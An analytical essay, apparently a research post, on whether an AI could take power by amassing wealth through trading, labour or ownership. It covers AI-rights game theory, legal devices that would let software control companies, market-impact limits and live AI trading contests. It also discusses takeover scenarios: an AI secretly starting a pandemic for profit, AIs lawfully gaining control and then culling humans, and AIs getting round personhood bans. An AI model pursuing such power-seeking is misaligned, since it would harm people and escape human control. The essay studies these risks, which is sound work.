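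Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, replied that this was like handing money to burglars so that they need not break in. An AI that would gain by breaking a law will look for ways to do so. Byrnes imagined an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. If it lost everything when caught, it would still average 1.2 times its original wealth. A cautious AI would refuse that bet, but one that cared only about the average would take it. Barnett answered that good laws could give most AIs, though not all, a reason to cooperate. That may be true, but a few exceptions could do enormous harm. Both positions allow for an AI making money lawfully at first, but they differ on whether it would keep obeying the law once breaking it became more profitable.

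### A game between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein turn a similar argument into a formal game. The game is between humans and AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. For AIs, it means anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

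| What the two sides do | Payoffs without AI rights (AIs, humans) | Payoffs with AI rights (AIs, humans) |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| Only the AIs attack | 5,000, 0 | 5,000, 0 |
| Only the humans attack | 0, 5,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000, 3,000 | over 5,000 each, after enough trades |

Without rights, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

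A simple right not to be deleted might not help, because humans could still make the AIs work for them. The AIs would obey only if they got more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans would exploit them only if doing so paid more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing time and go to court if the buyer refused to pay. In their model, each trade earns each side 3 points, and the two can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because the loser would have no court left to enforce it.

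Rights make peace possible in this game but don't guarantee it, because an AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking too. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should trade only if it thinks humans are more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance that they will is enough. Salib and Goldstein also leave out impatience, which they say would only increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the players are very patient. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000 in total.

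Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, even if AIs become better at everything. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing chips. A routine job would take the AI one hour, while a person paid $20 an hour would need ten. The AI comes out $800 ahead if it pays the person $200 and keeps designing chips. But if a second copy of the AI could do the job with $5 of computing power, nobody would pay a person $200 for it. In this example, human work keeps its value only while computing power is scarce.

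### Why AIs might protect other people's property

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, thinks AIs might respect human property even if human work became worthless. In *The case for AI property rights*, he points out that the other 49 US states could take everything in Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could legalize this by amending the constitution, and they would win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would fear being next and stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human owners alone.

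Assadi also cites Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized factories and grain after the revolution. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the seizures cannot explain the whole collapse.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could take property only from those who did no useful work, so working AIs would have little to fear. Assadi replied that newer models will eventually make today's AIs obsolete too, and an AI that expects to live off its savings would not want others to be free to seize the property of the idle. Filan suggested that AIs might be easier to upgrade than people, in which case they might never have to retire.

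Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses everyone else, because that AI would have no other owners to reassure. He gives a 5–10% chance to the rapid software improvement that could cause this. The argument would also fail if AIs could coordinate almost perfectly. It is strongest when many kinds of AI develop gradually, which is also when a single AI is least likely to gain decisive power. Even then, AIs as a group might come to own nearly everything.

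### Lawful and peaceful does not mean voluntary

Barnett doesn't think it would be very bad if AIs gained almost all the world's wealth by fair competition, and he would consider it much better than a violent takeover. One person replied that people can suffer terribly from a peaceful, lawful process they never agreed to. For example, AIs might invent an ideology so persuasive that people would accept starvation to feed a growing robot economy. Or they might get politicians to legalise heat pollution, then build self-replicating factories across the ocean floor until the seas boiled.

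Barnett answered that he would count the second case as violent and unlawful, partly because his critic had imagined the AIs bribing politicians. The critic said that legal lobbying could have the same effect. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on AIs obeying the law, because a contract protects the people who sign it, while those who live near the factory may have no say.

Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, feared that AIs might take power peacefully and then decide that humans used too many resources. The AIs could reduce people's rights through legitimate procedures, cull the population and keep a small number of people in something like a nature reserve. Erich Grunewald compared humans to Neanderthals, who died out even though modern humans suffered losses in fighting them and also fought one another. Barnett replied that a less capable population sometimes dies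 out, but that this does not make extinction the normal outcome.

### Could one producer outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a Forethought essay he called speculative, describes how one economy could produce an ever larger share of the world's output. An economy can build machines quickly, but its human workforce grows slowly. If AIs and robots did all the work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce still more output, and growth would keep getting faster.

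Davidson illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another, and they grow at 10% and 5% a year at first. The larger economy would be three times the size of the smaller after five years and 11 times after nine. After ten years, its output would be infinite, so the equation can only describe growth before physical limits take hold.

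Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined, and the United States has about a quarter. No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive, though Davidson thinks a country might accept a short slump in return for lasting dominance.

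Davidson is more worried about copying. A leading country has to invent new technology, which other countries can then imitate, and the leader's own companies would want to sell their technology abroad. An American AI might show German workers how to build better robots, but the new robots would then be in Germany. He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined effort to stop others from copying its technology.

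In an appendix, Davidson considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Then, before rivals caught up, it would have to acquire more physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, than the rest of the world combined. He puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy, but a company that began with $1 trillion of equipment and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months.

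The starting sum is conceivable, since five AI builders planned to invest up to a combined $828 billion in 2026. The growth rate is much harder to believe. Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI arrives. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and would take more than eight years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. He later added that a burst of AI software improvement could make much faster doubling more likely.

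A company growing this way would not have to find mispriced shares, and its own orders would not wipe out its profits as a trader's might. But it would need land, power and materials, and its factories would be hard to hide. Davidson expects the company would have to lobby hard to keep the government from stepping in, because so much industrial capacity could also produce weapons.

### An AI cannot own what it earns

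An AI system cannot legally own a share, a factory or a bank balance. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, explain that US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons with their own rights and duties. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI has yet received legal personhood anywhere. Developers own their AIs, and Salib and Goldstein note that an owner who promises to share profits with an AI can freely break that promise.

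A government could change this. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) says that a state could almost certainly give AIs some form of legal personality, and that other states would probably recognise it. In principle, one willing country might be enough to let an AI own property in many others.

The law professors Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki have argued that software may already be able to act through a company. In Bayern's method, a person forms a limited liability company, a type of firm whose owners are called members. The person adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's decisions, then gives up their membership. The company could still own shares and sign contracts, but it would have no human member who could overrule the program.

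It is uncertain how long such a company could last. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for state laws, lets an LLC with no members operate for 90 days. Another statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the operating agreement sets. Supporters of the idea can read this second statute as permission to continue indefinitely, but a sceptical judge could read the period as time to find a new member or close the business.

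Even if the arrangement worked, the company, not the AI, would own the assets. *Law at the Speed of AI* stresses that the law recognises the organisation and not the autonomous system inside it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes another type of company for AI agents, the "A-corp", which would still have an owner. An AI might not need either arrangement if one human owner always took its advice, especially since many states let people form an LLC without disclosing who owns it.

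US state legislators are trying to rule out AI personhood. Alexander and Caviola count 12 states where such bills have appeared since 2022, with the pace increasing from 2025. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. Tennessee's passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2 in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House approved a bill 94 to 2 in March. In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) describes a proposal that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

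Some of the newer bills would explicitly bar AIs from owning property or holding corporate office. But Alexander and Caviola point out that the laws already passed do not settle whether an AI may run a company. They suggest that a narrower ban, for example on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, would better address the risk of AIs accumulating power. They also warn that a sufficiently powerful AI might grow rich without legal status. A ban on AI ownership would do little to stop a human owner from letting an AI make all the decisions.

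### Where the three views part

Some people expect an AI to trade its way to power, sceptics expect rivals or governments to stop it, and others expect AI wealth to come from work and ownership. These three groups disagree about seven questions.

1. How much money can one trader take out of markets? The case for trading depends on the answer, while the case for work and ownership hardly does.
2. How well do AI systems trade so far? Poor results would hurt the case for trading much more than the case for work, since an AI can be an excellent engineer and a bad investor.
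3. What happened to people who cornered markets, by holding so much of an asset that others had to deal with them?
4. Where does lawful trading end and manipulation begin? A very large trader has to worry about this constantly, while a company that sells software seldom does.
5. Who would notice a large hidden position?
6. Can a buyer turn shares into control of companies and assets? A company that builds its own factories controls them from the start, but a trader has to buy control from others.
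7. Could a government halt the trader, or could the trader buy the government? Sceptics rely on the state to act, while the fear of a lawful but involuntary takeover assumes that wealth can change the law.

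## How much money can be taken out of markets

Percentage returns from trading fall as a fortune grows, because large orders move prices against whoever places them. Traders call this effect market impact. It gives every strategy a capacity, which is the amount of money the strategy can use before its own market impact removes the profit. The case for trading was based on a constant percentage return, however large the fortune gets.

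### One trader's extra gain is another's loss

Impact matters more because the profits come from other investors. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) divides investors into passive ones, who hold every share in proportion to its size in the market, and active ones, who hold anything else. Passive investors earn the market's return before costs. Since the two groups together own the whole market, active investors as a group must also earn the market's return before costs. An active investor can therefore beat the market only if other active investors fall behind it.

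Suppose a market is worth $100 billion, active investors own $60 billion of it, and prices rise by 10% in a year. The active investors gain $6 billion between them. If a skilled trader with $1 billion makes 40%, the others still make about 9.5% and may never notice. If the skilled trader has $30 billion and makes 40%, it gains $12 billion, so the other active investors must lose $6 billion, or 20% of their money. Many of them would move to an index fund, which copies the market and would have earned them 10%, and the trader would have few investors left to profit from.

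Sharpe's main result makes it hard for a trader to earn a very high return while managing a large part of the market. He also wrote that the winners must manage a minority of actively managed money, but that isn't strictly true, because a majority could each gain a little from a minority who lost heavily.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, found a gap in Sharpe's argument. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers change which companies they include, so even passive investors sometimes have to trade, and a skilled trader can profit from them when they do. This makes the pool of possible losers larger than Sharpe allowed, but somebody still has to lose, at least relative to the market.

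### How orders reveal what a trader knows

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) worked out how much a trader with better information can earn before its own orders reveal that information. His model has three kinds of traders. An insider knows what a share is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash for a house. Market makers set the price and take the other side of everyone's orders, but they see only the total, so they cannot tell the insider's orders from the noise traders'.

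The larger the total of buy orders, the more likely it is that the insider is buying, so the market makers raise the price in proportion to the total. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the share's true value, in dollars, as the market makers see it, and let *n* be the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order, in shares. In equilibrium, each share ordered raises the price by *s*/(2*n*), and the insider's average profit is *sn*/2.

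With *s* = $2 and *n* = 10,000 shares, each share ordered adds a hundredth of a cent to the price. If the share costs $100 and the insider knows it is worth $102, an order for 10,000 shares raises the price to $101 on average and earns $1 a share, or $10,000. Ordering 5,000 shares would earn $7,500, and ordering 20,000 would push the price to $102 and earn nothing.

That example has only one round of trading. If there are many rounds, the insider spreads its orders out, and the price reflects all of its information by the end. The market makers break even, so all of the insider's profit comes from the noise traders. If the noise traders double their trading, the insider's profit doubles. Even if an AI knew far more than everyone else, its profit would still depend on how much the noise traders trade, which it could not easily increase.

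Kyle's model also assumes a single insider. In later versions with two insiders who have the same information, each rushes to trade before the other, and the price reflects the information almost immediately. A firm would therefore profit less from an AI that other firms can match, or from running many copies of an AI that compete with one another.

### The square-root law

Kyle's model implies that an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. Real markets are kinder to large traders. The price move that a large order causes is roughly

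price move = *Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*)

where *σ* is the share's daily volatility, meaning the typical size of its daily price change, *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the value of all trading in the share that day, and *Y* is a number near 1. Consider a share with $1 billion of daily trading and a daily volatility of 2%. If *Y* is 1, an order for $10 million moves the price by 0.2%. An order for $40 million moves it by 0.4%, and one for $100 million by about 0.63%.

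Large investors split big orders into many small ones. *The Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Bouchaud, 2024) states that neither the number of pieces nor the time taken makes much difference to how far the order moves the price, as long as the trader doesn't account for too much of the market's trading while buying. Perfect scheduling would therefore save an AI less than one might expect.

In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) ran the most thorough test, using records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. They treated each run of buy orders or sell orders from one account on one day as a single large order. They then measured how the price move scales with order size, expressed as an exponent. An exponent of 1 means the price move is proportional to order size, and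 0.5 means it is proportional to the square root of order size. Across 2,299 sets of data on heavily traded shares, the average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected for a small bias in their method. For 1,293 active traders measured individually, the average was 0.493.

Sato and Kanazawa also listed 14 earlier measurements, from American shares to Korean options and bitcoin, with exponents between 0.4 and 0.7. That is close agreement for a rule about human behaviour. However, they left out days when price changes hit the exchange's limits, and a trader trying to take trillions out of the market might cause many such days.

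The value of *Y* is less certain than the square root. The Tokyo average was 0.84, but Sato and Kanazawa measured volatility as the gap between a day's highest and lowest price, which is usually about 1.6 times the standard deviation. With the standard deviation, the more common measure, *Y* would be about 1.3. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) studied Apple shares over 178 trading days and estimated *Y* at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. Vasaikar had to guess from anonymous data which small orders belonged together, so the Tokyo figures deserve more trust. He also fixed the exponent at one half, though a square root fit his data better than a straight line or a logarithm.

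Researchers still disagree about why the law holds. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reported that in Tokyo even the small pieces of a large order follow it, which suggests that the cause is mechanical and has little to do with what the trader knows. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) reported a compatible result from simulations of 2,000 shares, in which the law appeared only when traders split their orders and other people kept placing new orders to replace those already filled. If that is right, a very large trader cannot count on the law holding if other people stop replacing filled orders.

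### The best size for an order

Suppose a trader expects a price to rise by a fraction *e*, its edge. How much should it buy? The first shares cost almost the original price and the last ones cost the most. Averaged over the whole order, the extra cost is two thirds of the final price move, which follows from the area under a square-root curve. The expected profit is therefore

profit = *eQ* − ⅔*Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*) × *Q*

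The trader should keep buying until the price has risen by the whole of *e*, because after that each further share loses money. Setting *Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*) equal to *e* gives the best order size, *Q*\*:

*Q*\* = *V*(*e*/*Yσ*)²

At that size, impact takes two thirds of the edge and the trader keeps one third, so

profit = *Ve*³/(3*Y*²*σ*²)

For the share with $1 billion of daily trading and 2% volatility, an edge of 1% calls for an order of $250 million and yields about $0.8 million. An edge of 2% calls for an order of $1 billion and yields about $6.7 million. These formulas do not include the trader's wealth, so a trader with $250 billion makes the same $0.8 million from the 1% edge as one with $250 million.

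The example assumes that the trader holds the shares until the prediction comes true and can then sell them at the predicted price. If selling moved the price as much as buying did, the most profitable order and the profit from it would both be a quarter as large.

The example's orders, a quarter and all of a day's volume, are also larger than the evidence covers. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, noted that the law is typically observed for orders of up to about a tenth of daily volume. With orders limited to a tenth of daily volume, or $100 million, the 1% edge earns about $0.6 million and the 2% edge about $1.6 million. Relying on the law far outside that range would be risky, because *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) found that traders who overestimate how much price impact levels off as orders grow can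 turn a profit into a loss.

### What a much better forecaster could earn

The best argument for the trading route is that, in the profit formula, profit rises with the cube of the forecaster's edge. A forecaster with twice the edge earns eight times as much, because it gains more on each dollar and can also invest more dollars. On this formula, each equal increase in the edge adds more profit than the last, whereas sceptics expect extra intelligence to stop adding profit quite soon.

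The table considers a hypothetical trader who forecasts the next day's move in 500 shares like the one above. Forecast quality is the correlation between the forecast and the actual move, where 0 is worthless and 1 is perfect. The table applies the square-root law with *Y* = 1 over 250 trading days a year, ignores the cost of selling, and assumes that price moves follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between forecast and outcome | Average order, as a share of daily volume | Profit per year from 500 shares |
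|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | $0.2 billion |
| 0.1 | 1% | $1.3 billion |
| 0.2 | 4% | $11 billion |
| 0.5 | 25% | $166 billion |
| 1 | 100% | $1.3 trillion |

In their textbook *Active Portfolio Management*, Richard Grinold and Ronald Kahn rate a correlation of 0.05 as good and 0.10 as great. They warn that anything above 0.20 usually means a faulty test or a coming investigation for insider dealing. A trader with a correlation of 0.20 would need more than 90 years to earn $1 trillion from these 500 shares, while one with a correlation of 0.5 would need about six.

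The answer depends heavily on how predictable prices are, and nobody knows the upper limit. It is probably well below 0.5 for daily moves, because much of what moves a share tomorrow has not happened yet or is known only to people who may not legally trade on it. Competition lowers the limit further, because *e* is the part of the move that other traders have not already put into the price. Profit varies with the cube of *e*, so if rivals' AIs halve a trader's *e*, the trader loses seven eighths of its profit.

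The bottom rows of the table also depend on everyone else trading as before. Spread across all owners of the world's listed shares, a loss of $1.3 trillion a year would be only about 0.8% of the shares' value, and many investors have accepted fund fees of that size. But each day's losses would fall on whoever traded that day. A market maker that lost money on half of its business would widen the gap between its buying and selling prices or stop trading.

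In Kyle's model the market makers already know how well informed the insider might be and set their prices accordingly, so the insider's profit rises in proportion to its information and not to the cube of it. Traders in real markets seem slower to work this out. Bouchaud and his colleagues argued that picking out one participant's anonymous orders from all the others would take implausibly good signal processing, and concluded that impact probably depends on volume and not on what other traders have inferred about the participant. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) cites estimates that informed trades are a minority. A new and much better forecaster might therefore earn close to the cubed profits for a while. But firms that lost to it every day would have good reason to improve their own signal processing, perhaps with AI.

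### What the best traders earn

The most successful trading operation on record reached a limit on how much money it could invest without lowering its returns. Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, returned about 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). It made more than $100 billion in total trading profits. At 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in a decade. But Renaissance stopped taking money from outside investors, eventually paid them out, and for years has held the fund at roughly $10 billion by distributing its profits, because its managers believed that a larger fund would earn less on each dollar.

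This is good evidence against unlimited compounding, since the people with the most to gain from it chose not to attempt it. It is weaker evidence about an AI, because Medallion's capacity depended on the particular patterns it had found, and a better forecaster might find patterns that support larger trades.

Jane Street, with about 3,500 employees, now earns far more than Medallion. Most of its business is market making, which means standing ready to buy and sell and earning the small gap between the two prices. Its net trading revenue was $39.6 billion in 2025. Hudson River Trading earned $12.3 billion and Citadel Securities $12.2 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record 40bn trading haul*. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) put Jane Street 11% ahead of the trading business of JPMorgan, the largest American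 bank, which implies almost $36 billion for the bank.

Jane Street's revenue overstates its profit. The firm paid its staff $9.38 billion in 2025, as Quartz reported, and *Jane Street Group posts record $39.6 billion trading revenue* gives adjusted earnings of about $31.2 billion before interest, tax and some other costs. The revenue also includes gains on long-term investments, which are not trading in the usual sense. Sen, reporting for Reuters in 2026, wrote that stakes in the AI company Anthropic and the data-centre company CoreWeave helped lift a later quarter's results. So the firm with the best trading results in the world made part of its money by owning productive companies, as the advocates of work and ownership would have predicted.

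Jane Street's income has kept growing. By August 2026, it had taken in more than $40 billion since January, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). That was after it lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. The loss came partly from Asian shares and partly from its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI companies. Even a trader with Jane Street's record can lose more in a month than Hudson River Trading takes in during a year.

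Hedge funds instead make money by holding positions they expect to gain value. Citadel, a hedge fund firm that shares a founder with Citadel Securities, made about $16 billion for its clients in 2022. LCH Investments, which tracks the industry, estimated that the 20 most successful managers together made about $94 billion for clients in 2024, after fees, though some of that came from the market rising.

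A rough guess from these figures is that all skilled traders together earn $200 billion a year, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. The three specialist trading firms had revenue of $64 billion in 2025. If they all kept the same share of it as Jane Street did, they earned about $50 billion. Banks' trading desks take in more than that, but much of it is payment for serving clients, so another $50 billion seems a reasonable allowance for skill. Hedge funds add about $100 billion, counting their fees and subtracting what they would have earned from a rising market.

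An AI that took all of this would pass $1 trillion in about five years, faster than any fortune in history has grown. At that rate, it would still need about 170 years to buy half of all US listed shares at today's prices. It would also have to put every other trading firm out of business. Part of what those firms earn is a fee for a service that someone would still have to provide.

But traders make the $200 billion from mistakes that today's methods can find, and a better method could find more, as the table of forecasts shows. I suspect that people who disagree about the trading route differ most on how much more. Those who think markets are already nearly as accurate as they can be will treat the current total as all the money available, while those who think human traders miss most of what is knowable will expect many times that amount.

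### More markets and slower strategies

A trader who has reached capacity in one market can move into another. Trading twice as many stocks with the same edge would double the profit, but forecasts for related assets tend to be right or wrong together, so buying ten oil companies is partly the same bet made ten times. Very large markets help less than their size suggests, because government bonds and major currencies trade in huge volumes but move little from day to day. For a forecaster of given quality, profit in the formula is proportional to volume times volatility, so a market with ten times the volume and a quarter of the volatility offers only two and a half times the profit.

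Even in a large market, a trading strategy may have limited capacity. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) tested a strategy for trading gold futures and used the square-root law to estimate how much money it could hold. The stress tests suggested a limit of less than a billion dollars, although the paper's title refers to "billion-dollar capacity".

Slower strategies are a better way around this limit. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) shows that a portfolio's capacity rises as its turnover falls, because trading less often incurs impact costs less often. Larger price changes also take time. Suppose a trader correctly expects the example share to gain 10% more than the market over the next year. Under the formula, the trader would then order $25 billion of shares and make a profit of about $830 million, a thousand times what the 1% edge earned. If the trader spread this buying over the year,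 its purchases would make up about a tenth of each day's trading.

That large profit from a single company is the strongest argument against the claim that impact alone rules out an AI fortune. But the trader makes it once a year instead of every day, and an order worth 25 days of trading is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the law. It also takes a long time to learn whether forecasts of yearly returns are any good, since ten years give only ten results for each share. And a $25 billion holding in one company is hard to keep secret.

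Jane Street, which made its name trading within milliseconds, has been moving a little toward holding positions for longer. Sen reported that strategies holding positions for between several minutes and several days helped the firm's results in the first quarter of 2026.

### Leverage and the Kelly rule

A trader with $10 million and a good strategy might borrow to reach its best order size, *Q*\*, years earlier than it could with its own money alone. Borrowing more after that doesn't help, because *Q*\* depends on the market, not on whether the money is borrowed.

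Borrowing too much can also stop a fortune from growing, even when forecasts are sound on average. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction of their money a gambler should bet each time to make it grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that either doubles or loses the stake, that fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A gambler with a 55% chance of winning should therefore bet 10%.

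For an investment, the same rule gives a leverage of *μ*/*σ*², where *μ* is the expected yearly return above the interest rate and *σ* is now the yearly volatility. At leverage *L*, the long-run growth rate above interest is about *Lμ* − *L*²*σ*²/2. The second term is subtracted because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. For example, someone who loses 50% and then gains 50% ends up with 75% of what they started with.

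A strategy with an expected return of 10% above interest and a volatility of 20% grows at about 8% a year without borrowing. At a leverage of 2.5, which is the Kelly amount, it grows at 12.5%. At a leverage of 5, it does not grow. A trader who believes that the return is 10% when it is really 5% will choose 2.5, which is twice the correct amount, and will also get no growth. Smaller errors matter much less, and a trader who overestimates the return by a tenth will still get almost the maximum growth.

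Market impact lowers the best leverage further as the trader gets richer. *Forecast-to-Fill* adds an impact cost to the growth formula that rises faster than the size of the position. This hardly matters for a trader with little money, but a very rich trader's best leverage can fall below 1, which means leaving some of the money out of the strategy, as Renaissance does when it pays out Medallion's profits.

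Kelly's rule also assumes that the trader can keep betting until the odds work out, but Situational Awareness could not count on that. Doherty and her colleagues reported that in July 2026 its AI investments fell, its lenders demanded more margin, and it sold a large part of its shares to Citadel in a last-minute deal. Jane Street also uses leverage, with a balance sheet that Disruption Banking put at 5.4 times its own capital in early 2025. A market maker's holdings partly offset one another, though, so they are less risky than a single bet of that size.

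### Other people's money

Like leverage, investors' money can let a trader skip the early years of compounding, and clients, unlike lenders, cannot demand margin. But it does not increase a strategy's capacity. A strategy that can earn at most $5 billion a year can return at most 50% on $10 billion and 5% on $100 billion. Renaissance kept its best strategy for its own staff and offered outsiders separate funds that trade more slowly and have earned much less.

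Managing outside money brings in fees. A firm that charged 1% a year on $1 trillion would collect $10 billion whether or not it beat the market, and its income would grow with the sum it managed without shrinking as a percentage of it. To attract that much money, the firm would need a good reputation, a sales force and regulators' approval more than an exceptional forecaster. It would also hold shares worth far more than its owners could buy themselves, though clients could withdraw their money.

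## How well AI systems trade so far

In public tests, language models that trade on their own have mostly lost money or earned less than an index fund. Trading firms profit from other kinds of software, but their staff choose the strategies and limit the risks. To gain power through trading, an AI would have to outperform these firms without the help of such staff.

### A theory of AI traders that learn from prices

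Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) worked out in *The Limits of AI Trading* when an AI that learns only from prices can earn more than people with private information. In their model, traders buy and sell one asset over many rounds, and its true value changes each round. Each human trader has a private, imperfect estimate of the value. The AI traders have no estimates, so they try different rules for how much to buy or sell at each price and gradually favour the rules that have earned the most, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Noise traders, as in Kyle's model, make the price an imperfect guide to the value.

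The AI traders all eventually settle on the same rule, whatever rules they started with, and it is the best rule for someone who sees only the price. But as more AI traders adopt it, their orders use up the opportunity, and each one's profit falls towards zero.

The humans differ in skill. Naive ones trade on their private estimates and ignore what the price reveals about everyone else's, while the most sophisticated use both. In this model, traders with more accurate estimates of the value earn more on average. The most sophisticated humans always beat the AI because they have all of its information plus their own estimates. The AI beats the naive humans when the price is a more accurate guide to the value than a private estimate.

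The AI can earn more than naive humans only if private estimates are neither very accurate nor very poor and there is not too much noise trading. If the estimates are very accurate, naive humans do well without learning from the price. If they are very poor, the price contains little information for the AI to learn from. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the asset's value, *c* a measure of trading costs, *h* the share of traders who are human and *m* the share who are naive humans. The AI always earns less than naive humans if the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders is above *hs*/(2*c*). If it is below *ms*/(2*c*), the AI earns more than they do for some middle range of accuracy.

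Suppose 60% of traders are human, half of them are naive, and *s* and *c* are both 1. The two limits are then 0.3 and 0.15. With noise of 0.1, the AI would win whenever the typical error in a private estimate was between about 0.4 and 2.6, and possibly outside that range too. The range is quite wide, but as in Kyle's model, there is little profit to make in a market with so little noise trading.

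The model assumes that its AI traders have no information of their own, which leaves out the main reason to expect an AI to trade well. It therefore mostly shows that traders who know more beat traders who know less. An agent that read company accounts, contacted suppliers and studied satellite photographs would count as an informed trader, and under the model it could be the best informed of all. The crowding result probably does apply to copies of one research agent, although *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that informed AI traders can learn to collude without communicating.

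In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) gave simulated AI investors public signals as well as prices. The investors behaved much like an ideal trader who knew exactly how the market worked, but fell measurably short under some conditions.

### Contests on live markets

Live markets test a model on outcomes that could not have been in its training data. The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, in which the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in October 2025. The models traded perpetual futures (futures with no expiry date) on six cryptocurrencies. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, they received prices, volumes and similar numbers but no news. They made a decision every two or three minutes and paid real fees.

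Leverage of up to 20 times made the results very noisy. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,300 in its account and bought $67,000 of bitcoin. A 1.5% fall in the price would have cost it a tenth of its money. Bitcoin rose instead, and the model made about $1,800 in under 16 hours, but it still finished the season with a heavy loss.

Of the six models in the Alpha Arena trading tournament, only Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1 made money. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that the other four lost between 31% and 63%, while the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* imply losses of between 42% and 59%. On ForkLog's figures, the six models together lost about 30% of their money.

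Nof1 then ran four contests at once for eight models, using tokens that track US technology shares. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in a contest where models could see how their rivals were doing. Qwen, which had won the first season with 43 trades, made 1,418 in that contest, while Grok made 158.

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a team winning a championship. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models real money to trade on two of these exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. All six lost money on Kalshi, and more research was not associated with better results. The models did much better on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for bets instead of choosing from a fixed list.

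In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models traded currencies, precious metals and a share index at live prices. Qwen came first here too, though a previous winner would have a one-in-ten chance of winning again by luck.

| Contest | Starting money per model | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | $10,000 | 17 days from 18 October 2025 | from −63% to +22% | Sina |
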